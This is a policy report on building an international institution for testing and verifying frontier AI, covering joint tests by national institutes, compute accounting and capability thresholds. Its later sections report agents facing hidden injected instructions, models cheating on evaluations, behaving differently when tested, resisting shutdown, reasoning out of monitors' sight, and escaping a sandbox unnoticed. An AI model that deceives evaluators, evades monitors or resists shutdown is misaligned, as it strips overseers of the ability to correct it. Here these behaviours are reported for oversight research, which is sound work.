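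In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. The signatories included American, European, Chinese, Korean and Emirati firms. Each promised to assess severe risks before deployment, to define the level at which it would find a risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. This promise is stronger than anything in the Call, but each company chose its own risks, levels and tests, and no outsider had to approve them.

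The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the most detailed of these texts. Companies may decline to sign it, but if a developer of the most capable models does not follow the code, the AI Act legally requires it to show in some other way that it evaluates its models and reduces their risks. According to the Network's guide, evaluations under the code have to be reproducible and valid both within the test and beyond it. The code also requires independent outside evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. The second exception could excuse many companies while there are so few evaluators.

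Technical standards bodies have concentrated on how organisations manage AI. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards organisations published in 2023, describes a management system for companies that make or use AI. An auditor can certify that a company has a procedure for handling risks without testing a model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has addressed model testing more directly in AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated tests, and the Network's guide builds on it.

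| Text | Risks | Outside testing | After a bad result | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code of conduct, 2023 | Broad list, from weapons to bias | Recommended | Reduce the risk, with no fixed limit | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001, 2023 | Left to the organisation | Auditors examine procedures | Correct the procedure | None, unless a law or contract requires it |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Severe risks that the company identifies | Where appropriate | No deployment above the company's own limit | None |
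| EU code of practice, 2025 | Four named risks and any others the company finds | Required, with two exceptions | No release until the company finds the risk acceptable | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law |
| The Network's guide, 2026 | Left to the tester | Written for outside testers | Not covered | None |

Under all the texts written for developers, developers should look for severe risks before release and involve outsiders to some extent, but they also decide, at least at first, whether a result is acceptable. An international standard would add most by changing who makes that decision.

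The institutes have similarly agreed on points that hardly any scientist would object to, and left open questions that matter more to a regulator. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists the eight points of consensus and five open questions that the Network published in February 2026. The points of consensus include clear objectives, repeatable methods, estimates of uncertainty and attention to different languages. The open questions are whether testers should start from a theory of how an ability leads to harm, what they should put first when money is short, how much to disclose, how uniform their reports should be, and how to test a whole AI system and not only the model inside it.

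The guide that followed in July standardises the easiest part of the institutes' work, which is running automated tests that already exist, mainly tests of what a model can do. It doesn't cover how to build new tests or interpret results. It also excludes attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of whether a model helps people do harm, tests of how a model is inclined to behave, and agents, the kind of system behind the incidents that alarmed the signatories. The Network plans to cover agents next, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

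### How aviation standards come to bind

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, makes technical standards binding without a new treaty for each one. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, its Council of 36 states adopts a standard by a two-thirds vote and sends it to all members. The standard takes effect unless a majority of members register disapproval, and states are then supposed to bring their own rules into line with it. Under Article 38, a state that finds this impracticable must immediately notify ICAO of the difference between its practice and the standard, and ICAO tells the other members.

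A state can therefore opt out of most standards by notifying ICAO in writing. Other states, however, have to recognise its airworthiness certificates and pilots' licences only if these meet the minimum standards. For decades ICAO also had little means of knowing whether states that reported no differences were complying. In 1999 it began regular mandatory audits. The auditors check whether a government has the laws, inspectors and licensing procedures to supervise its aviation industry, and leave the supervision of airlines to the government.

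Thailand's case shows how much an audit can do. In January 2015 ICAO's auditors found serious gaps in the way Thailand certified its airlines, and Japan and South Korea soon stopped Thai carriers from adding flights. In June ICAO published a "significant safety concern", its gravest type of finding. In December the US aviation authority downgraded Thailand's rating, which barred Thai airlines from opening new routes to the United States. Thailand set up a new regulator and recertified its international airlines, and ICAO withdrew the concern in October 2017. ICAO had no power to ground aircraft, but its finding gave other governments a reason to use their control over airports.

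If states copied ICAO's system for AI, a country with frontier developers would either write the testing standard into its law or declare publicly where it departs from it. The institution would audit the national institute or regulator, so it would not need to enter every company. It could also revise its standards without the slow treaty amendments that the IAEA's Statute requires. But a new ICAO standard takes about two years from proposal to adoption, and a leading AI company releases several models in that time. ICAO keeps much of the technical detail in manuals, which are easier to change. An AI institution could likewise put the duty to test in the standard and the test itself in a manual.

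Aviation's pressure on states to comply would be harder to copy in frontier AI. A country can refuse to let a foreign airline land. A government could also block a foreign model offered over the internet, but its own companies would lose a useful tool. The right of states to notify differences from a standard is an even bigger problem. Aviation can tolerate these differences because they are spread over thousands of standards and 193 states. In frontier AI, the United States alone could lawfully exempt most of the leading developers from a standard on outside testing by notifying a difference.

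### What the institutes can do now

The UK founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of a government department and had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, report that it has found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models by testing them before release. But they point out that it has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on developers' goodwill, and they consider its access under threat. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes its position as delicate as calls for regulation grow. A company that shares its models voluntarily may share less if the institute's findings can stop a release.

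The institute needs no permission to test open-weight models, which anyone can download. It found that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had about the same cyber abilities as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. An international institution without access to closed models could learn a fair amount by testing open-weight ones, but its knowledge of cyber abilities would be about half a year behind the best closed models.

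The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of NIST called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 that gave it access to new models before and after release. The Secretary of Commerce has since directed it to develop guidelines and help industry write voluntary standards, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). That mandate does not give the center regulatory powers.

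The EU's AI Office is in a much stronger legal position. It is part of the European Commission, which under the AI Act can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access to the model, including its source code. These powers took effect in August 2026 and are backed by fines. The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they also work on policy and support European AI companies.

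Singapore's institute is based at Nanyang Technological University and has led much of the Network's testing with Moonshot, an open-source toolkit. Japan's is part of the government's agency for promoting information technology and works mainly on guidance and test methods. Neither is a regulator. The French institute, INESIA, links several existing public bodies. Australia relied on university, government and private research groups for its part in the 2025 tests. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate but no documented computing capacity of its own, according to Adan and colleagues.

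### The Network and its joint tests

The institutes first met as a network in San Francisco in November 2024. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They called themselves the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when they adopted the present name and the UK became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the members' evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. This is probably not the whole reason. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names, and NIST writes that American participation should promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. A US government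 with those aims can more easily stay in a network if its stated purpose is measurement rather than safety.

After the maths and reading tests of 2024, the members tested safeguards in languages other than English. For *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) translated more than 6,000 English prompts into nine other languages and put them to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The prompts covered violent crime, other crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules. Safeguards were usually somewhat weaker in the other languages than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English results. They were weakest against attempts to trick the model. In some languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, a model would begin with a warning and then give part of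 the harmful instructions anyway.

The next exercise tested agents, and the Network first published its results in July 2025. In one strand, two models had to handle 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were harmless, but a file or website contained a hidden instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model behaved acceptably in 46 per cent of cases on average and the other in 23 per cent. The best average in any language was about 57 per cent, compared with a best result of 99 per cent for some groups of prompts in the earlier language test.

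These figures sound worse than they are, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not complete one. A single pass rate across such different tasks would be a poor basis for a standard because, as the French team concluded, it is extremely difficult to interpret.

The exercise was more informative about testing than about the two agents. Two other models graded the results. Depending on the language, human graders disagreed with one model in 15 to 36 per cent of cases and with the other in 23 to 41 per cent. The automated graders were usually too lenient, and they were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In English alone, agents appeared at least seven times to notice that they were in a simulation, so their behaviour there may be a poor guide to their behaviour outside it.

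A separate strand tested two openly released models on cyberattack tasks. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that its office was one of three members to run these tests. One set had 79 tasks, and each model attempted each task ten times. A search of the failed attempts found signs of faults in the test computers in 40 per cent of one model's failures and 13 per cent of the other's. Seah and colleagues think the faults may have made the models look less capable than they were. If such faults went undetected in a safety test, a dangerous model could pass.

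The Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) explains that the purpose was to improve methods, not to rank models. None of the reports describes members jointly testing an unreleased model. The reports on the language and agent exercises each list nine participants. The United States, which had helped lead the first exercise, is not among them. The Network has therefore shown that nine very different members can work together on a common test, but not that all ten would, or that developers would give them early access.

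Members also do not share the work equally. Adan and colleagues reviewed the published records of the exercises and found that the institutes in charge also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Australia, France, South Korea and the EU ran some tests of their own. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud such as phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them and provided the scoring method. Money cannot be the only explanation, because Canada is rich. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that both countries may have chosen their roles.

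The Network and the Call overlap only partly. The President of the Republic of Finland published the first list of twenty countries supporting the Call. Four of them are individual members of the Network: Australia, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. Eight more belong to the EU, which is a member and whose Commission President signed. The remaining eight (Bahrain, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Moldova, Norway, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates) have no seat. France, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States are in the Network but were not among the first signatories. The institutes of the last two have had the best-known arrangements for testing models before release. Although it is outside the Network, Norway agreed with the United Kingdom in November that AI Norway and the AI Security Institute would share practice on security and testing, according to the Cabinet Office's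 *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The statement creates no legal rights and does not promise Norway access to any model.

### Who would do the testing

The cheapest arrangement is for the institution to write the methods and leave all testing to the national institutes. It could start with a few dozen experts, and developers would not have to reveal their secrets to anyone new. But each government would then report on its own companies. Even three friendly institutes acting in good faith got different scores for the same model in 2024, and a government that wants its national champion to pass could influence a score in many ways without falsifying anything. Other states would have to take the result on trust, which verification is supposed to avoid.

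The institution could reduce this problem by accrediting the institutes as its laboratories, as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons does with national laboratories. Those laboratories have to pass regular proficiency tests before they may analyse samples from its inspectors, and each sample sent off-site for analysis goes to at least two of them. For AI, the institution could give every candidate laboratory the same model with a known hidden ability and see which ones find it. Two accredited institutes from different countries would then test each new frontier model. A foreign government would have much more reason to trust their results than those of an unaccredited national institute.

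The weakness of accreditation is that an American company would have to give an unreleased model to another state's laboratory, and that state's intelligence services might be very interested in what the model can do. Few institutes would qualify at first, mostly those that already run the joint tests, so accreditation could make the present inequality permanent. To remedy the inequality in joint tests, Adan and colleagues suggest that every participant should get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work, including the scoring. The same remedy would suit accredited laboratories.

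The institution could test models for countries that have no safety institute. Most of these countries have no frontier developer to supervise, but their citizens use the models, often in languages that developers and testers know badly. The institution would rarely need special permission, because the models are already on the market, and the testing would meet the signatories' demand that all regions have access to trusted evaluation. It would also give these countries a practical reason to join, as technical help does in the IAEA. The poor performance of automated graders in Kiswahili, Hindi and Telugu suggests that much of this work remains to be done. However, testing models after release would do little about the dangers that prompted the Call. The institution would also have to compete for staff with AI companies that pay far more. And if it chose all the tests itself, the countries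 it served would be no better able to question a result than they are now.

Alternatively, the Network could grow into the institution. It already has members, common tools, a coordinator and a first guide, and it includes the United States and the United Kingdom, which a new body would still have to persuade to join. In November, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) recognised the Network's possible role in making test methods and results comparable across regions. But the Network works by consensus, and its members have spent the past year moving it away from anything that sounds like regulation. NIST has announced that the American center will use it to advocate US interests. If the Network gained the power to accredit institutes or audit governments, the United States might well leave, which would remove the main advantage of building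 on it. Governments could avoid this by keeping the Network for scientists to agree on methods, and giving accreditation and audits to a separate institution with a mandate from its member states.

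## Verifying that developers and states keep to the standards

Accredited laboratories could establish how a model performs on a test, but not whether the developer sells that same model, how its staff use it, or whether the developer is training another one elsewhere. The Call's phrase "enable verification" does not specify whether the institution would check these things itself or help others do so.

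Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, argues that too few organisations outside the companies can test frontier AI, so governments may come to depend for evidence on the firms they are trying to regulate. Komaitis proposes building expertise in many places and connecting it, as on the internet, where one body writes technical standards, regional registries manage addresses and nobody runs the whole network. The comparison is imperfect because a network that ignores internet standards cannot exchange data with the others, whereas a developer that skips a safety test can still sell its model. Checkers in many countries would still need somebody to secure their access to developers.

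Which arrangement works better depends on what needs checking and on who holds the evidence.

### Four things to check

Suppose a developer declares that it tested a model for cyberattack skills and that the model scored below the limit. To confirm this, a verifier needs the tasks, the full record of every attempt, the tools and computing budget the model had, and a chance to repeat part of the test on the same version. The developer holds all of this unless an outsider ran the test. The score alone is weak evidence because a model can appear to solve a difficult task by exploiting a flaw in the task or its surroundings, and a verifier would have to read the records to notice. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations.

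Checking that customers get the model that evaluators tested is easier, in principle. The core of a model is a file of numbers, called weights, and a standard mathematical function can turn that file into a short fingerprint that changes if any number changes. An evaluator can record the fingerprint during the test, and somebody independent can compute it again on the servers that customers use. If the two match, the weights are the same. But a product also includes instructions, filters and tools, which can alter its behaviour considerably, so the record has to cover them too. The developer and the cloud company that runs the servers hold this evidence. With an open-weight model, anyone who downloads the file can do the check.

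Outsiders can see much less of how a developer uses a model internally. Only the developer has the evidence, which consists of logs of which staff and agents used the model, what permissions they had, what alarms went off and how the company responded. Tests shortly before release cannot replace these logs. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of a recent security breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it.

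The hardest thing to show is that nobody is carrying out a large undeclared training run, because no document can prove that none is under way. A verifier would need to know everywhere such a run could happen and what the chips there were doing. Chip makers, data-centre operators, electricity companies, customs authorities and intelligence services each hold part of this evidence, and many are outside the developer's country.

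Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the problem similarly in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, starting from a framework that the IAEA uses. A verifier has to confirm that declared uses of computing power follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. The researchers point out that a verification system is only as robust as its weakest part. An institution that evaluates models well but doesn't know where the chips are would therefore give a suspicious government little assurance.

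### Declarations and records

Every check starts from a declaration, in which a frontier AI developer would list its most capable models, its tests, its large training runs and the data centres it uses. Declarations are useful if they are specific enough to be disproved. For example, an evaluator can check in a few days a claim that the developer ran 200 specified tasks ten times each on the model with a given fingerprint, but it is almost impossible to disprove a claim that the developer "tested the model for cyber risks".

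Records made at the time are better evidence than summaries written months later, but developers would hesitate to hand over detailed logs. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) rely on cryptographic commitments. The developer computes a short string from a record and gives the institution only the string, which reveals nothing about the record's contents. If the institution later asks for the record, it can check that the record matches the string. The institution could therefore hold thousands of these strings and ask to see a random sample of the records.

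A commitment proves only that a record has not changed since the developer committed to it. A verifier also needs people on site or trustworthy hardware to check that the record was accurate in the first place.

### Evaluators with a desk in the company

On 12 September 2026, nine days before the Call, Dario Amodei offered to place outside evaluators inside Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). They would get desks, badges and access to training and safety procedures. According to *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026), they could publish their main findings on risks and incidents, and say what access they had not received, without Anthropic editing the text. Until then, outside testers had mostly worked with limited access and often remotely. Elon Musk and Sam Altman supported the plan within hours, and Demis Hassabis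 of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft soon did too.

Evaluators replied with conditions in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September signed by more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations. The signatories want every frontier company to take in several evaluation organisations with different expertise. They say no AI company should own or govern these organisations, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on their findings. They also want evaluators to be open about their methods and the access they had. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) lists further demands, including protection from retaliation and access to the company's board and to the same systems and data that the company's own assessors use.

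The companies have kept their promises to different degrees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Altman pledged in September. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting a different, weaker promise, which companies made in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

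Embedded evaluators are well placed to check tests and internal use because they can see the logs and talk to the people who wrote them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they start from a developer's safety claims and try to verify or falsify each one. For example, if a company says its monitoring covers every agent its staff use, the evaluator can list the agents and look for any that the monitors miss. Apollo also warns that the scheme may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings don't affect the company's decisions.

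The company still chooses the evaluators, agrees the terms with them and could presumably end the arrangement. A company that never made the offer has no obligation to let anybody in, and none of the five company heads runs a Chinese firm. An inspector, by contrast, enters under a law or treaty. Governments could merge the two roles by giving evaluators a legal right of access, and there is some support for this in the industry. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that the company endorsed a plan for compulsory third-party reviews. The institution could then write the standard terms, accredit the evaluators and receive their reports.

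### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

A large training run involves engineers, technicians and managers, and some of them would probably notice a serious breach. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready for use. Staff would report privately, and only on a narrow set of violations, so that the programme did not become a general outlet for company secrets. How well the programme works depends on how many people know of a breach and how loyal they are to those responsible.

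Whistleblowers are harder to protect across borders. An employee who tells a domestic regulator about a skipped test may be legally protected, but someone who tells an international institution about a secret government project could be prosecuted for revealing state secrets. States would have to agree in advance that such reports are lawful, and the institution would need a way to receive them without exposing the sender. Even so, staff in some countries would be much more afraid to report violations than staff in others. A year without reports would therefore be weak evidence of compliance, especially in countries where staff are most afraid.

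Inspectors could also interview several employees separately about a training run, then compare their answers with one another and with the records. Harack and colleagues think states could set up such personnel-based checks comparatively quickly. They would not let an agreement depend on these checks alone, because people can be unreliable and giving them access creates security risks.

National intelligence services can look for hidden projects without permission. But they seldom want to explain how they got their information, and other states cannot easily tell whether it is correct. When the United States gave the IAEA satellite images of North Korean sites, the agency still had to ask for access to confirm what the images showed. An AI institution could likewise accept tips from governments, but it would need its own right to investigate them.

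### Counting chips and data centres

A United Nations (2025) brief on verifying frontier AI names computing power as one of the most promising things to check. Data and algorithms are just as necessary for training, but people can copy them in seconds. Electricity is easy to measure, but factories and ordinary data centres also use a lot of it.

An accounting system would begin with the chip makers, who would report each sale with the chips' serial numbers. Data-centre operators would report where they installed the chips, and inspectors would visit to check the reports against the machines. Satellite images could help find large undeclared sites, although Baker and colleagues treat the images only as a supplement. They propose to cover only clusters with the computing power of thousands of advanced chips, in use for several months. A lower limit would cover many businesses unrelated to frontier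 AI and, eventually, consumer hardware.

Governments could expand their tracking of chips and the machines that make them without waiting for a treaty. Determining what the chips are computing would take much more than knowing where they are.

### One training run in numbers

Developers rarely publish the size of their current runs, and Anthropic says it cannot publicly share details of its computing power. This example therefore assumes a run of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days. That is a reasonable size for a large run, since Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that frontier development was approaching hundreds of thousands of chips and tended to take several months. The H100 is an older chip whose specifications are well known. A developer in 2026 would probably use newer chips and need fewer of them for the same work.

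| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | Assumed |
| Time | 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds | Assumed |
| Top speed of one chip | 10¹⁵ operations a second | Approximate specification |
| Share of top speed achieved | 40 per cent | Assumed, typical of large runs |
| Power for each chip, with servers and cooling | 1.4 kilowatts | Assumed, twice the chip's own 700 watts |
| Total computation | 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations | Chips × speed × share × seconds |
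| Total power | 140 megawatts | Chips × power |
| Electricity used | About 300 gigawatt-hours | Power × 2,160 hours |

The computation is about eight times what Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B, the model in the institutes' first joint test, and about 30 times the threshold of 10²⁵ operations above which the EU's AI Act presumes a model poses systemic risk. The power would supply more than 100,000 American homes.

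Before entering the building, an inspector could easily see signs of a large cluster, because a site that draws 140 megawatts needs a large grid connection and a lot of cooling equipment. After counting the chips, the inspector could also calculate the largest run that the cluster could have completed alone in a given time. For this cluster, running at top speed for 90 days, the limit is 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations.

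Power meters beside the chips would show when they were busy. If the developer declared a run of only 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, the meters would show about twice as much chip activity as that run should need. The chips might have worked at half the expected efficiency or spent half their time on something else, and the inspector would know which weeks of logs to ask for. The meters would not identify the model and might not show whether the chips were training it or running it for customers.

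A 5 per cent error in the inspector's estimate would be about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is more than the EU's threshold. With this kind of accounting, an inspector could probably rule out a second frontier run at the site, but could miss a smaller run that still exceeds the threshold.

The inspector could check what the chips computed by replaying part of the run. Suppose the developer saved the state of the model every hour, which gives 2,160 segments, and had given the institution a commitment to each. The inspector picks 22 segments at random and repeats them on 1,000 trusted chips. Each segment takes about 100 hours, so all 22 take about three months. If 10 per cent of the segments differed from what the developer declared, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.9²², or about 90 per cent. If only 1 per cent were false, the chance would be about 20 per cent. These figures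 assume that a false segment always fails the replay, which researchers cannot yet guarantee.

With all these checks, the inspector would know roughly how large the run was and have good evidence that it produced the declared model, but the checks would not show whether the model is dangerous.

### Hardware that attests to what it computed

Replays are slow and depend on records that the developer kept. Some leading AI chips can already produce a record themselves, using a security feature called "confidential computing". This feature runs a program in a protected part of the machine that the machine's owner cannot look into. The chip can also issue a signed statement of which code it ran, and a verifier can check the signature remotely.

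Harack and colleagues describe how states could use this to test a model without the developer revealing the model or the verifier revealing its tests. The verifier wants to keep its tests secret because a developer who knew them could train for them. In their scheme, hardware in the developer's data centre makes commitments to the code, data and weights. The developer then sends the files, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together. Machines there confirm that the files match the commitments, run the verifier's tests on them, and release only the results.

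Chips are hard to trust because they are among the most complex things people make, and nobody can inspect the whole structure of a finished one without destroying it. Chinese and American inspectors would have little reason to believe statements signed by each other's chips. For this reason, both research groups also consider devices outside the chip. A network tap could record the data chips exchange, and sensors could measure their power use. Such devices do not need the most advanced manufacturing, so two rival states could make them together or test each other's. They could also work with many chips already in use.

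The proposed institution would be a natural operator for a neutral data centre. The centre would have to be secure enough for companies and intelligence services to trust it with some of their most valuable files, which would be difficult for a new organisation to achieve.

### What is usable now

| Means | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations with commitments | The cryptography is mature | The original record may be false |
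| Evaluators inside companies | Started in autumn 2026 | Depends on the company's consent |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Little preparation needed | People may stay silent or lie |
| Register of chips and data centres | States can start now | Does not show what chips compute |
| Network taps | Perhaps months to build, longer to prove | Unsolved technical and security problems |
| Power sensors and replays | Research needed | Small runs fall within the margin of error |
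| Security features in existing chips | Available on some leading chips | Rivals may not trust the maker |
| New security features in chips | Several years | Old chips stay in use |

The two large studies of 2025 largely agree that verification needs further development. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. They rate a system for detecting and responding to computing emergencies as "maybe" possible in the same period, and expect rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain hard to verify. Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent layers of verification. Three use hardware, and the others rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence gathering. They believe each layer could eventually provide meaningful evidence alone, but that the hardware layers are not yet secure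 enough to rely on.

Harack and colleagues think that, with focused work, engineers might design, build and install verification devices outside the chip in as little as several months, but Baker and colleagues list basic problems that engineers would have to solve first, such as how to prove from network data that a cluster ran only the declared job. Harack and colleagues also say that the cost and time of using such devices at scale are unknown, so their estimate is probably better read as the time to a first working system than to one that rival powers would trust.

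All these estimates assume that governments and companies will pay for the work. In their July appeal, AI company staff called on the US government to support an international effort to build such tools (Fortune, 2026). The institution could pay for prototypes and invite hostile experts to attack them before any treaty required their use. This would be a modest way to enable verification, and the institution would need no power over any company to do it.

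Other checks can start before the hardware is ready. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that states can constrain frontier development and deployment in ways that can be checked through reporting and independent audits. The evaluators now entering companies could supply much of the evidence about tests and internal use. To find hidden training runs, the institution would need chip registers, cooperation from governments and, at some point, the right to visit data centres itself.

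### Secrecy and falling compute needs

Trade secrets also limit what evaluators can publish. Anthropic shows them details that could help competitors or criminals, and the evaluators share only their evidence and conclusions. Other governments would have to trust the evaluators' judgement, and one that distrusts the United States may not trust an American non-profit either.

Military work is even harder to verify, because the information that proves a state is keeping an agreement can also expose what its armed forces are doing. Harack and colleagues assume that military and intelligence services will use AI for their most sensitive work, and advise states not to put AI data centres next to other secret installations, so that later inspections cause less alarm. An agreement could exempt military sites, as the nuclear-weapon states keep theirs outside IAEA safeguards. Assurances about undeclared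 training would then not cover those sites, so their value would depend on how many advanced chips the sites held.

If better training methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train in 2026 would take 12,500 in 2029, even without better chips. A register designed for sites of 100,000 chips would then miss most places that could train such a model. Baker and colleagues answer that the most advanced models of the day have kept needing more computing power despite such improvements. If that continues, states can use chip accounting to identify who is training the newest models for some years. It will be much less useful for preventing the spread of abilities that were new three years earlier.

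Harack and colleagues designed their proposals to cope with rapid progress in algorithms and with training spread over many smaller data centres. Verification therefore has to cover small sites as well as large ones, which requires more devices and inspections and gives more businesses a reason to object.

### Models that are harder to test and monitor

Even if a developer is completely honest, a test can mislead, because a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives the example of an AI agent that cooperates in testing but resists shutdown once it is defending a real network. A verifier could confirm every detail of such a test and still be wrong about the model. IAPS also notes that developers have used models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, to help build and repair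 the systems that evaluate them. To judge whether a test was sound, an inspector would therefore have to find out which people or models wrote the software for it.

If tests beforehand are unreliable, it becomes more important to watch models while they work. AISI uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Developers commonly have one model monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how such oversight might change. The institute followed this with measurements in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026), which found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the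 researchers had anticipated.

One test measured how much models can reason without writing it down. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The previous best was about six minutes. The more a model can reason this way, the less a monitor can learn from its text. Recent models were also better at keeping a topic out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute did not measure how often models do this without instructions.

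In another experiment, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with below 15 per cent for earlier models.

Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 per cent of the runs, so it succeeded unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complicated steps. The results show that a monitor that was adequate for last year's models may not be adequate for this year's, but they do not measure how often a model would escape in ordinary use. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

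A standard for internal use should cover how well monitors detect problems, as well as whether they are running. Evaluators can check the logs to verify that every agent had a monitor running, but this doesn't establish whether the monitor would have noticed anything, which can change with each new model. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on tests that the institute ran before models were released, so such measurements are feasible by the time a standard would need them. The institution could ask developers to report them for every frontier model and could publish the trend. IAPS recommends that developers preserve the readable reasoning that monitors depend on. If a standard included that recommendation, evaluators could check compliance by comparing a model's written reasoning with its subsequent actions.

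## Capability thresholds and the calling together of states

Governments can make little use of verified test results until there is agreement on which results require them to act. The Call addresses this in the institution's third task, which is to convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". Somebody must first define a threshold, measure a model against it and declare the threshold crossed. The institution then notifies states, which meet and decide what to do.

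| Step | What the Call leaves open |
|---|---|
| Define the threshold | Whether states, the institution or companies write it, and how they can change it |
| Measure | Whether a developer's own result counts, and whether tests cover models that only its staff use |
| Declare it crossed | Who decides, and how certain they have to be |
| Notify states | Who has to tell whom, how quickly, and with how much of the evidence |
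| Meet | Which states attend, how soon, and whether developers take part |
| Decide | What majority it takes, and whether the result binds anybody |

The declaration is probably the easiest step to obstruct, because a government that wants to avoid a meeting only has to dispute that a model has crossed the threshold.

A red line is a stricter limit, which a developer may not cross at all. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a September 2025 appeal, asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms".

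### Thresholds on computing power

The EU's AI Act has one of the clearest thresholds in law: it presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that a model will reach it, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for example after an alert from its panel of independent scientists.

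Computing power is a convenient measure because models trained with more of it are generally more capable, and developers can estimate it without running dangerous tests. They have to reserve chips well before a large training run, so they can estimate the total, and the law can require notice, before the model exists.

The amount of computation used to train a model is only a proxy for its ability, and it becomes steadily less reliable as training becomes more efficient. It also doesn't show what a model is good at, so a model that can help design a virus may have taken no more computation to train than one that cannot. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it work longer on each question, which adds nothing to the training total.

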